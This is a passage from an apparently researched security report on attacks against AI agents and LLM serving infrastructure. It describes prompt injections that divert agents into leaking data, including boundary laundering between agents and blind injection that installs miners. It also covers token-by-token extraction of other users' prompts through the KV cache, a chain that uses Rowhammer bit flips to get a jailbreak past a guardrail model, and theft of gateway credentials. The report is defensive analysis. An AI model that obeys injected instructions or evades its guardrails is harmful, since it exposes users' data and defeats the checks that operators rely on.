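How much an attacker can steal this way depends on the sandbox's permissions. A default role in Amazon's starter kit could read all of a customer's S3 storage and all the passwords and keys in the customer's Secrets Manager. The attack combined untrusted input from the spreadsheet, the role's access to private data, and the use of DNS to send that data out.

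BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. After the public disclosure in March 2026, Amazon said that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which places the interpreter in a private network the customer controls. The Hacker News reported that Amazon also recommended a DNS firewall and that the finding had a CVSS score of 7.5 but no CVE identifier.

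BeyondTrust reports that Amazon changed course soon afterwards and closed the DNS route in Sandbox mode on 15 April 2026. In its current documentation, Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises only "limited external network access" in this mode. AWS also offers customers an automatic configuration check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which marks any custom interpreter in Sandbox or Public mode as non-compliant.

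VPC mode alone does not block the DNS route. Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports a test on 26 April 2026 in which DNS lookups still left an interpreter in VPC mode when the customer had not set up a DNS firewall. This is one practitioner's result, but it agrees with Amazon's advice to use VPC mode and a DNS firewall together. A DNS firewall does not stop code from connecting directly to an IP address, as AWS's *Network architecture* warns, so the operator also has to restrict which addresses the interpreter can contact.

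### Keeping the three conditions apart

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

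Property C covers damage as well as leaks, so an agent that can delete files has it even if it can't send a message. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person must approve the agent's actions or the developer must find another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that reads and answers email. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without private data, which removes B. Or it could write only to trusted recipients and ask the user to approve every other message, which restricts C. The first option limits the assistant's usefulness and the second cuts it off from the user's mail, so most developers would probably choose the third. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks.

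An agent can change its properties during a session if it does so in a safe order. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently turn off external communication and open the company's files. The web pages remain in the model's input, so if the agent turned communication back on, an instruction in one of them could make it send the files out.

Meta supports the rule with reasoning and examples, not measurements. The reasoning is sound, but a developer can apply the rule only by knowing every channel through which data can leave, and the cases above show that one is easy to miss. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a developer who listed only its tools might have overlooked the browser that displayed its answers and concluded that Copilot lacked C. An operator who believed Amazon's description of Sandbox mode would have made the same mistake about AgentCore.

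The trusted-sender option has a similar weakness. A colleague may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may take over the colleague's account. In either case, the agent processes untrustworthy input that it is configured to trust.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach lets an agent have all three properties but controls which data can reach which action. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed the leading example, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in 2025.

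CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the content the tools return. It writes a short program that lists the steps, and a separate interpreter runs the program. If the user asks to send Priya a summary of some meeting notes, the program fetches the notes, gets a summary from a quarantined model, and sends it to Priya. The quarantined model reads the notes but cannot call tools. An instruction hidden in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter fetched the notes.

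This separation, which Willison proposed in 2023, doesn't protect the values the steps use. Suppose the user instead asks the assistant to send the summary to whoever organised the meeting. The address now comes from the notes, so an attacker who can edit the notes can choose the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches tags called *capabilities* to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, and it can refuse to send private notes to an address the policy doesn't permit.

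The tags would have mattered in EchoLeak because the attack could work without changing the plan. The employee asked a question, and the correct plan was to retrieve documents and write an answer. A quarantined model that read the email alongside the company's files could still have put the attacker's address in that answer. The policy could have stopped the leak only if its author had treated displaying an answer as a way for data to leave.

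#### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools while injected text tries to divert it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance.

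In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts at the tasks (37.5 per cent), about half its success rate without the checks. Both models they tested this way had the same score. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a different system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks, but only 8 when its developers turned on similar policies. CaMeL completed 7. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from strict flow rules, which forbid steps that some tasks require.

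Without the policy checks, CaMeL let a few attacks through. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 combinations, the attack needed a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never include, so separating the two models should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already included the necessary tool. With one model, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attempts in this harder group. Two-thirds of the combinations hardly test the flow rules, so a high overall score on this benchmark is weak evidence that those rules work well.

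Two attacks also succeeded in the easier group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file specified. The attacker could then choose the steps, even though the planning model never saw the attacker's text.

*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because CaMeL generates whole programs where an ordinary agent writes a short tool call.

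#### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found two ways for data to escape CaMeL's tags. In a simplified version of the first, a program marks a customer as rich and then removes the mark only if the account balance is low. CaMeL updates a value's tag only when a step changes the value, so if the balance is high and the mark stays, CaMeL continues to treat the mark as public. A later step can send an email if the mark is still there, and the email reveals that the balance is high.

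The other gap is in the ordinary code around the interpreter, which retries a program after a failure. The interpreter's tracking does not cover this code. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it, and 20 answers are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million.

FIDES, another design from 2025, deliberately accepts some leaks to remain usable. It does not track secrets that affect only which steps a program takes. It also has an option that lets short values, such as yes or no, pass a policy, though its developers switched this off in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer who sees such a value pass cannot tell whether it was harmless or part of a leak.

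The agent Randori uses a programming language whose flow tracking its developers verified with machine-checked proofs. Its programs can *endorse* an untrusted value, which means stating in the code that the value may count as trusted. The planning model writes these statements before any untrusted text arrives, and a reviewer can find them. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs do not cover cases where a developer mislabels a data source or forgets a check on an outgoing tool.

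Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but also cannot pay a genuine bill. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. Flow rules can show that the payment details came from the file, but the user asked the agent to use those details, so only a check on the payment itself, such as a list of known payees, could distinguish a forged bill from a genuine one.

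#### Agents that give each other instructions

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gives work to a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the same data to an outside address.

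The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data and kept it from their planning models. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions, so its planning model received the hidden text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* because data loses its untrusted status as it passes from one agent to the next. They also derive, under mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

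Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for tagged data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures differ little, so the applicant example is better evidence that protecting each agent separately is insufficient. They ran these tests without security policies, so the results show how well the design protects an agent's choice of steps, but not how well it limits where data may go.

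Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested. A stronger model can more often write a working program for data it is not allowed to see. But better models would not recover the tasks that CaMeL failed in the banking tests because its policies forbade a necessary step.

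## Attacks through shared memory, caches and hardware

CaMeL controls which data can reach a tool, but it does not control the inference engine that runs its models. An engine often serves many customers at once, and one customer's requests can slow, corrupt or reveal another's without using tools or injected text. An attacker who can also run programs on the same machine may be able to change what a safety filter reads.

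### Why customers share an engine

Engines share resources mainly because GPU memory is scarce. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the KV cache at roughly 1 megabyte per token, so the cache can grow larger than the model's weights. Batching requests also makes better use of the processor. Customers who use different fine-tuned versions of a model can also share one copy of the base model, with a small adapter for each version.

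Engines save more memory by reusing *prefixes*, the opening parts of prompts. If one customer asks a travel assistant for "a quiet hotel in Rome" and another asks for "a quiet hotel in Oslo", the engine can process the shared opening once and keep one copy of the results. Reuse ends at the first token that differs, because each cached result depends on every token before it.

Sharing lets two valid requests interfere with each other. The times in this example are illustrative.

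| Time | Event | Effect on customer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A sends a short question | None yet |
| 12 ms | The engine finishes a step | A receives the first word |
| 15 ms | Customer B sends a request with permitted options that add a lot of work to every step | None yet |
| 20 ms | The engine starts a step for A and B together | A waits |
| 2,020 ms | The engine finishes that step | A receives the second word, about two seconds late |

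A filter that examined either request separately would find nothing wrong. If B had the engine alone, the extra work would delay only B.

### GRIEF, a fuzzer for groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF to find faults of this kind. GRIEF is a *fuzzer*, a program that generates many varied inputs and watches for failures. It varies a whole schedule of requests, including their text, length, arrival times, adapters and any cancellations by the client, and sends the schedule to a running copy of vLLM or SGLang.

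Crashes, hangs and long delays are fairly easy to detect. Silent corruption is harder to detect because the reply may still read well, so GRIEF compares the results of matching prompts. It then replays the schedule under controlled conditions and checks the log-probabilities. It reports some kinds of anomaly only if they recur in at least two-thirds of the reruns.

In a July notice from the University of Maryland, Brachfeld (2026) counts 16 vulnerabilities and four CVE identifiers, up from 15 and two in the May paper. Neither account explains the difference, but it probably arose because the researchers were still waiting for identifiers when they wrote the paper. The number of confirmed flaws stayed at ten, so the two extra identifiers do not show that developers accepted more of the findings.

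#### One client that stops everyone else

In one test, eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server running a small model on an H100 GPU. Zhao and colleagues then added one attacking client, which sent the same valid request repeatedly, with at most one in progress at a time.

| Period | Ordinary requests that received a first token | Median wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
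| During the attack (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s |
| After the attack | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

The server stayed up and reported no errors, and the GPU sat idle between steps. The attacker's request added work for the CPU, and the operating system kept suspending the loop that drives the engine. A fairer scheduler inside the engine would not help, since it cannot run while that loop is suspended. A limit on requests per customer would probably not stop the attack either, because the attacker sends so few.

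The SGLang crash described earlier belongs to a related group of faults. GRIEF found it after about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts, and a replay crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server crashes slightly after the requests that cause the fault, so its log shows mostly normal activity until then.

#### A disputed case of wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues also found that a request could apparently change the answer to another customer's request processed alongside it. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model school mathematics problems ten times under each of three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the suspected fault.

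In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her mother. The model gave the correct total of 87 when it ran alone. When it ran alongside the trigger, it wrote an equally fluent solution that left out the friend's 24 and gave 63. Three unrelated trigger texts produced identical corrupted output, so an attacker could disturb an answer but not choose what the wrong answer would be.

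It is uncertain whether this is a security flaw. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the proposed patch did not fix the problem and the flaw's existence is disputed. A third party quoted in the entry suggests a cause other than a security flaw. When vLLM groups requests differently, it may use different calculation routines, and small rounding differences between them can change an answer. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy of the record last modified on 28 October, still lists the flaw as disputed.

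Answers stayed stable when a normal request ran alongside, which is evidence against rounding as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the trigger may have produced a differently shaped batch. Unrelated triggers gave identical results, which fits both explanations. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how it groups requests. If the wrong answers persisted with that setting on, rounding could not explain them.

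More seriously, Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. The mathematics case is not an example of this, because none of the trigger's text appeared in the victim's answer. Zhao and colleagues tested only servers they controlled and do not claim that an attacker could target a particular victim.

### Reading another customer's prompt through the cache

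Prefix reuse can reveal what other customers have typed, even if the engine has no bugs. Wu and colleagues showed this with PromptPeek, an attack on SGLang that recovers a prompt one token at a time. SGLang's default scheduler at the time gave priority to the waiting request whose opening words had the longest match in the cache, so the order of the replies revealed which of the attacker's guesses matched.

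Suppose a doctor has sent a prompt that begins "My patient has diabetes", and the attacker has already recovered the first three words. Treating each word as one token, the attack continues as follows:

1. A language model on the attacker's own machine suggests likely next words, such as "been", "a" and "diabetes".
2. The attacker fills the server's queue with copies of a dummy request that ends in an unlikely symbol, which puts the dummy's text in the cache.
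3. The attacker sends one request for each guess, followed by more dummies.
4. The scheduler finds a four-token match for the dummies and the correct guess, but only a three-token match for the wrong guesses. The reply to the correct guess arrives among the dummies, and the wrong guesses come last.

The attacker needs only an ordinary account, but must be able to send many requests and limit each reply to one token. The attacker must also know how the scheduler works and how the model splits text into tokens, which providers often publish. The requests must reach the GPU that holds the victim's cached text.

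#### What PromptPeek recovered

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a local SGLang server running Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt in advance.

| Type of prompt | Recovered in full | Recovered in part | Not recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks, from a prompt marketplace | 56 | 102 | 22 | 4,843 |
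| Instructions to play a role | 120 | 33 | 0 | 1,502 |
| Single instructions | 899 | 101 | 0 | 2,183 |

The attack's average success rate of 95 per cent for unknown prompts includes partial recoveries. The marketplace prompts were the hardest to recover because they contained emojis, typing errors and odd symbols that the attacker's model could not predict. A single rare word can stop the attack, since each guess builds on the words before it.

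The attack is much easier when the attacker knows the template, which is realistic because everyone who uses the same application may send the same one. An attacker who knew the template recovered the complete user input for 170 of the 180 marketplace prompts. In one case, 60 guesses were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height from a health-advice prompt.

The guess counts understate the traffic because they leave out the dummy requests. The server could run 16 requests at once, and the method calls for more than 16 dummies before the guesses in each round and more than 16 after them. Wu and colleagues took their measurements with one guess per round, so 1,502 guesses would imply more than 50,000 requests. Sending many guesses in each round reduces this number, but a provider could still look for long runs of nearly identical requests with one-token replies.

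The attack also depends on how long the victim's text stays in the cache. PromptPeek worked consistently with up to about 200 simulated users, each sending 40 requests every three hours. With more users, the engine cleared old entries sooner and the attacker recovered shorter pieces. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how competition for a server makes cache attacks less reliable. Moving old cache entries to ordinary memory or disk would keep them available for longer, which would help the attacker.

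Wu and colleagues did not test public clouds, where an attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's. Some serving frameworks send each request to the machine that already holds its prefix, which would remove this obstacle. The study provides strong evidence that an operator's own shared server can leak, but it does not show how often the attack would work against a large provider.

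### Separating customers' caches

Wu and colleagues suggest that the scheduler could ignore small differences in match length, so that an attacker would have to guess several tokens at once. If each token had ten plausible values, requiring three new matching tokens would raise the possible guesses from 10 to 1,000. This would hinder PromptPeek, but *Mirage* (2026) describes two other attacks, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, that measure how quickly a reply begins. Even if the scheduler ignored the cache completely, replies would still begin sooner for cached text.

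*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) attributes all three attacks to the engine looking up cached results by their tokens alone. Its remedy, KVGov, adds to each lookup a secret value that depends on the authenticated customer, so an attacker who guesses the victim's exact words no longer finds the victim's entry. *Governing the KV Cache* also states that the three attacks reconstruct prompts 100 per cent of the time, which overstates PromptPeek's results.

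#### What separation costs

With separate caches, the engine has to process and store a common prefix once for each customer. Suppose 30 customers use an application whose standing instructions are 2,000 tokens long. At 1 megabyte per token, a shared copy takes about 2 gigabytes, while 30 separate copies take about 60 gigabytes, or most of the A100's 80 gigabytes. Processing the instructions again for each customer's first request also delays the first word of the reply. Later requests from the same customer can reuse that customer's copy.

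Several designs try to keep part of the savings. *Governing the KV Cache* presents a variant, boundary salting, meant to preserve reuse between customers. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), tries to detect private text and shares only the rest. Both designs still share some text, so an attacker may be able to test guesses about it. Under SafeKV, a private passage that the detector misses would remain exposed.

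Another option is to share the cache but hide the difference in speed. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines the limits of this strategy. If the server delays a cached reply until an uncached one would have been ready, the attacker learns nothing from the wait. The operator still saves computation, but customers no longer get faster replies.

#### When a gateway hides who the customer is

Separation works only if the engine can tell customers apart. An AI gateway may send many customers' requests to a provider with a single key, so they appear to the provider as one customer. According to Promptfoo, which publishes summaries of AI security research, the study *KeyPooling* found cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations. The researchers had pooled the keys deliberately, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

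This weakness comes from the combination of two interfaces. The provider correctly separates its account holders and the gateway correctly checks each customer, but the customers share the gateway's key, so the provider treats them all as one account holder. To fix this, the gateway would have to use a separate key for each customer or pass on a customer identifier for the provider to use in its cache lookups.

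Information can leak even when caches are perfectly separated. *Mirage* mentions attacks that use the lengths of tokens in an encrypted reply, and others that use timing differences from *speculative decoding*, in which an engine drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. Separating caches also would not stop the starvation attack, because customers would still share an engine loop.

### Cascade: software flaws, hardware faults and jailbreaks

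The attacks described so far need only access to the inference API. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who may also exploit software libraries or share hardware with the victim. Given the attacker's goal and level of access, its framework uses a language model to search a collection of known attacks for steps that can be combined. The collection includes 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 CVE entries.

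The main example is an attack chain against a three-part pipeline. A *query enhancer* rewrites the user's request, a *guardrail* model classifies it as safe or unsafe, and a generator writes the answer. The attacker wants the generator to receive a *jailbreak*, a prompt worded to make a model produce harmful content it would otherwise refuse.

The attacker first exploits a software flaw to crash the query enhancer, which would otherwise change the jailbreak's exact wording. Many pipelines treat the enhancer as optional and skip it when it fails. The attacker then flips a bit in the guardrail's memory so that the guardrail classifies the request as safe. The generator has its own copy of the request, so it receives the jailbreak unaltered.

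The bit change relies on *Rowhammer*, a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory changes bits in neighbouring rows. Banerjee and colleagues used 50 harmful prompts to compare three places to change a bit.

| Change in the guardrail's memory | Guardrail evaded | Calculated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a chosen harmful word into another word | 82% | 65–67% |
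| Make the guardrail ignore a chosen harmful word | 72% | 57–59% |
| Give a random word enormous weight | 94% | 75–77% |

The last method works best because most words in a harmful request are harmless, and a large weight on one of them leaves the rest with little influence. It also requires less precision, since the attacker does not have to find a particular word.

#### What Banerjee and colleagues measured and what they assumed

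The figures in the last column are products of separate rates, not the results of complete attacks. For the random-word method, the lower figure comes from:

0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75

The first number is the chance of causing the bit flip, which Banerjee and colleagues took from an earlier Rowhammer paper. The second is how often the guardrail failed after the value changed, which they measured themselves. The third is the jailbreak's success rate, from an automated search that found working text for 41 prompts.

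| Part of the attack | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Crashing the query enhancer | Known flaws that could do it, but no success rate in the calculation |
| Running a program on the guardrail's machine | Assumed, on the basis of earlier work on public clouds |
| Flipping the bit | Rates of 97.3% and 99.3% from two earlier papers |
| Fooling the guardrail after the flip | Tests on 50 prompts |
| Jailbreaking the generator | Tests on an open model, with an average of 123 minutes per prompt on four GPUs |

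The calculation treats the crash and the shared machine as certain. If each had only a 50 per cent chance, independently of the other, the 75 per cent would fall to about 19 per cent. The borrowed flip rates may also be too high here. One comes from an attack that planted a backdoor in a model's weights, which stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded. A prompt stays in a guardrail's memory only briefly, so the attacker would have to flip the right bits in a short time.

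The jailbreak search needs access to a model's weights. Banerjee and colleagues argue that text prepared on an open model can also work on a closed one, but they did not include a transfer rate in the calculation. When they tested the guardrail without any bit flips, it blocked only 63 per cent of the harmful queries that the small generator had failed to refuse, which suggests that many attackers would find it easier to attack without a hardware fault.

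#### How realistic the required access is

The hardest requirement for the attacker is running a program on the same machine as the guardrail. This is plausible where an operator runs containers on rented machines shared with other tenants. An operator can prevent it by reserving whole machines for its own pipeline, unless the attacker can run code on them through another flaw.

Some other combinations in *Cascade* need much less access. In one, a crafted prompt exploits a flaw in LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, to run commands on a database. The attacker can then plant false information that the model later retrieves and repeats to other users. Normally the attacker would need permission to write to the database or control of a public source it copies from, but with the LangChain flaw, sending a prompt is enough.

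In another combination, Banerjee and colleagues hid a malicious software package in a model for distribution through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The package sent users' queries to an outside server. The victim has to install the model, but the attacker does not need access to the victim's network. In a third combination, the attacker needs a physical device that reads data passing between a machine's components to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This attack is realistic against a robot or a device in the attacker's possession, but hardly realistic against a guarded data centre.

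Banerjee and colleagues also note that the guardrail attack may not need Rowhammer. A flaw that lets an attacker write outside a program's intended memory could change the same value without a shared machine. The attack would then resemble the chains in Triton and LiteLLM, and the operator could block it by patching the flawed library. The operator could also stop the service when the query enhancer fails, instead of skipping the enhancer, but an attacker who can crash the enhancer could then shut down the whole pipeline.

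## How stored credentials spread a compromise

The Rowhammer attack in *Cascade* requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. In the intrusions that companies reported in 2026, attackers did this through ordinary software flaws. They then did not need hardware faults, because the programs they took over held passwords and keys for other systems.

### Why one program holds so many keys

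A gateway needs a credential for every service it contacts. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an attacker who gains control of a LiteLLM gateway can take its database login, the key for every connected model provider, and the master key, which gives administrator rights over the gateway. If the gateway also manages tool connectors, the attacker gets the tokens for those tools as well.

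LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but it must decrypt them to use them, and the decryption secret is on the same machine. Encryption therefore protects the keys if someone steals only the database, but not if someone can run code on the gateway. Brandefense points out that such an attacker can collect everything the gateway process holds without extra privileges or access to a second machine.

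Other parts of an AI service also handle credentials. RAGFlow, a program that finds passages in a company's documents for a model to use, stores its users' model settings, including provider keys. Kestra, a workflow engine that runs sequences of automated tasks, needs credentials for the systems those tasks access.

Storing provider keys in a gateway reduces the damage from a breach of one application but increases the damage from a breach of the gateway. Suppose 20 applications each use four model providers. Without a gateway, the company has 80 copies of provider keys to protect, and an attacker who takes over one application gets four of them. With a gateway, each application holds only a virtual key, which the gateway issues and can limit or cancel, so an attacker who takes over one application gets only that key. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets all the provider keys and can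 issue new virtual keys.

### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described attacks on a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server and a Kestra server, and stated how confident it was about the entry point in each.

| System | Likely way in | Credentials within reach | Next system reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | The exposed gateway (high confidence) | Provider keys, master key, database login | The gateway's database in the Azure cloud | Stolen keys, cryptomining, lasting access |
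| RAGFlow | The exposed application (high confidence), through an unknown flaw | Provider keys that users entered after the break-in | None observed | A program in place to steal new keys |
| Kestra | A flaw that bypasses the login, CVE-2026-49869 (high confidence) | Settings of other containers | Docker's control channel on the same machine | Cryptomining, collection of data |

#### LiteLLM

The attacker ran code inside the gateway's process. Microsoft considers the evidence consistent with the chain that combines LiteLLM's connection test with Starlette's Host-header flaw, but does not say it confirmed this route. The code read the process's environment variables, picked out those whose names suggested a key or password, and sent them to the attacker's server. It tried three ways of sending them in turn, in case one was missing or blocked.

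One of the stolen values contained the login for the gateway's database. The database accepted the login because it was genuine, and the attacker copied the virtual keys that the gateway had issued and the model settings, which could include provider keys. If an operator patches a gateway after such a theft but leaves the virtual keys valid, the attacker can keep using the company's models as an ordinary client.

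The attacker also installed cryptomining software, which uses a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency, and disguised it as a system service. Before mining, the attacker searched for competing miners and deleted the scheduled jobs that would have restarted them. Finally, the attacker added their own login key to a service account, so patching LiteLLM alone would not have kept them out.

#### RAGFlow

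The attacker made RAGFlow request a URL on a service that security testers use to record incoming connections, which looks like a test for SSRF. Several days later, the attacker ran code in the same process. Microsoft lists several published flaws that could have allowed this, but has low confidence about which, if any, was the cause. Its monitoring could not show which part of the software had executed the attacker's code, because all the relevant code runs in one process.

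The attacker then added a hidden component to RAGFlow that loaded each time RAGFlow started. Whenever a user entered a new provider key, the component copied it and sent it out. It suppressed its own errors so that RAGFlow would keep working if the copying failed. Microsoft saw no cryptomining.

Replacing the company's keys, the usual response to a leak, fails if the operator enters the new ones in the altered application, because the attacker gets those too. The operator has to rebuild the application before replacing the keys.

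#### Kestra

An attacker who gets past Kestra's login can run code without a second flaw, because Kestra is built to run tasks. In the body of its report, Microsoft expresses high confidence that the attacker used CVE-2026-49869 to bypass the login, but the summary table lists the flaw only as relevant context for an attack on the exposed server.

The attacker's Kestra workflow started a shell with access to the *Docker socket*, which is used to control the containers on a machine. The attacker used the socket to read other containers' environment settings, which may contain cloud keys and database passwords. Securing each of those containers against outsiders would not have prevented this, because the attacker reached them from Kestra.

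The attacker also installed a miner. A later script collected data and saved it in Kestra's own key-value store, where someone with access to Kestra could retrieve it. A defender looking only for suspicious files or uploads to unknown servers could have missed this.

### A gateway that sends its keys to the wrong server

The attacker in Microsoft's LiteLLM case ran code to collect the keys. In October 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed an SSRF flaw in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-59823) that could let an attacker obtain them without running code. A gateway normally includes the provider's key in each request it forwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker could use the flaw to redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose the keys.

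Moving the keys to a separate store would not prevent this, because the gateway would still fetch the right key and send it to the wrong server.

Check Point also found that LiteLLM let callers change its running configuration without verifying that they were allowed to (CVE-2026-35029). An attacker could use this flaw to make the gateway load malicious code from cloud storage. Exploiting either flaw requires an account, but any account is enough.

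LiteLLM version 1.83.9 fixed the two flaws. Operators who had upgraded only to 1.83.7, the version Horizon3.ai recommended as protection against the earlier chain, were still vulnerable to anyone with an account. Infosecurity Magazine describes what attackers could do with the flaws but mentions no victims.

### What honeypots recorded

A honeypot is a decoy server that records what visitors try to do. It has no legitimate users, so everyone who contacts it is scanning the internet or attacking. In 2026, several groups set up honeypots that imitate AI services.

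#### Wiz's 90 days

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama, LangChain and other AI software for 90 days. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (Wiz, August 2026) groups the attacks on these decoys into three patterns.

Some attacks targeted MCP functions exposed to the internet. Attackers sent LiteLLM made-up tokens, some only one character long, and used its connection test to start programs. In one attack, the program installed a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid MCP reply, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory, which left little evidence on the disk.

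The second pattern was *blind prompt injection*. The attacker sends an agent a prompt that tells it to run a command, but can't see whether the agent runs it. The command therefore looks up a domain name that the attacker controls, and the lookup confirms that the agent has a working shell tool. The attacker can then have the agent download a miner. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts, so it inferred the prompts from the commands and known techniques.

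The third pattern was that attackers used specialist knowledge after breaking in. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, where a search for password files would not find it. Others prompted the model behind a gateway for its name, which would tell them whose service they could use. One attacker hid a miner in a folder named after the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. An administrator might easily overlook it on a server that runs AI tools.

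Wiz also cites outside researchers who linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks that use the full LiteLLM and Starlette chain. Help Net Security had found no confirmation of such attacks. The reported link is a reason to patch quickly, but Wiz gives no details of the evidence, so the link does not prove how any particular victim lost data.

The number of companies that could face such attacks is harder to estimate. Wiz's survey of cloud environments found that 90 per cent run self-hosted AI software, 81 per cent use managed AI services and 63 per cent host their own models. These figures do not measure exposure, because a company that runs Ollama on a private network counts the same as one that leaves it open to the internet.

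#### An academic study of Ollama

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) give exact counts for a single program. Their decoy, Ollure, imitates Ollama's API without running a model. They ran two versions of it in a commercial cloud and the same two in a university network from 29 June to 20 September. The simpler version gave fixed replies, while the other remembered earlier requests and could answer simple prompts, such as a sum or an instruction to repeat a word.

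In 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| Purpose of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out the software version or the available models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sending a prompt or other input to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, exporting or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the traffic was automated probing. Even the prompts were mainly tests, such as simple multiplication, that would show whether a real model was answering. The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one address sent up to 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total.

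The most serious attempts were among the few requests to manage models. Some visitors entered file paths in place of model names, including paths to cloud credentials and private login keys. Others attempted server-side request forgery (SSRF) using internal addresses, such as the cloud metadata service's address. Some tried to hide cryptocurrency-mining commands in the instructions for creating a model. One visitor tried many such attacks in a row and labelled them with CVE numbers, but some of the numbers did not exist or referred to unrelated vulnerabilities. This suggests that an automated tool was trying attacks indiscriminately.

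Only 24 requests, from 12 addresses, called the push function that the Bleeding Llama chain uses to export stolen memory. The chain therefore can't have been common on these four decoys, but this is weak evidence about its use against servers that hold real data.

#### What a decoy cannot show

The decoys that Elzer and colleagues built had no usable credentials and no connections to other systems. They could record an attempt to steal a key, but not what an attacker would do with it. The study found no attempts to move to another system, but the decoys made such attempts impossible.

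Honeypots cannot show how often attacks succeed against real companies, because a real server may be protected by a patch, a firewall or an alert administrator. They also tend to miss targeted attacks, because an attacker who wants one company's data has no reason to visit an unknown server with no customers. A honeypot that runs open-source software attracts attacks on that software, so it shows little about attacks on the private systems of providers such as OpenAI or Google.

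Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes another network of decoys, on which some attackers tried to exploit new flaws within a day of publication. This helps operators plan updates, but Zenity does not report how many attackers were that fast or how many of their attempts would have worked against a real server.

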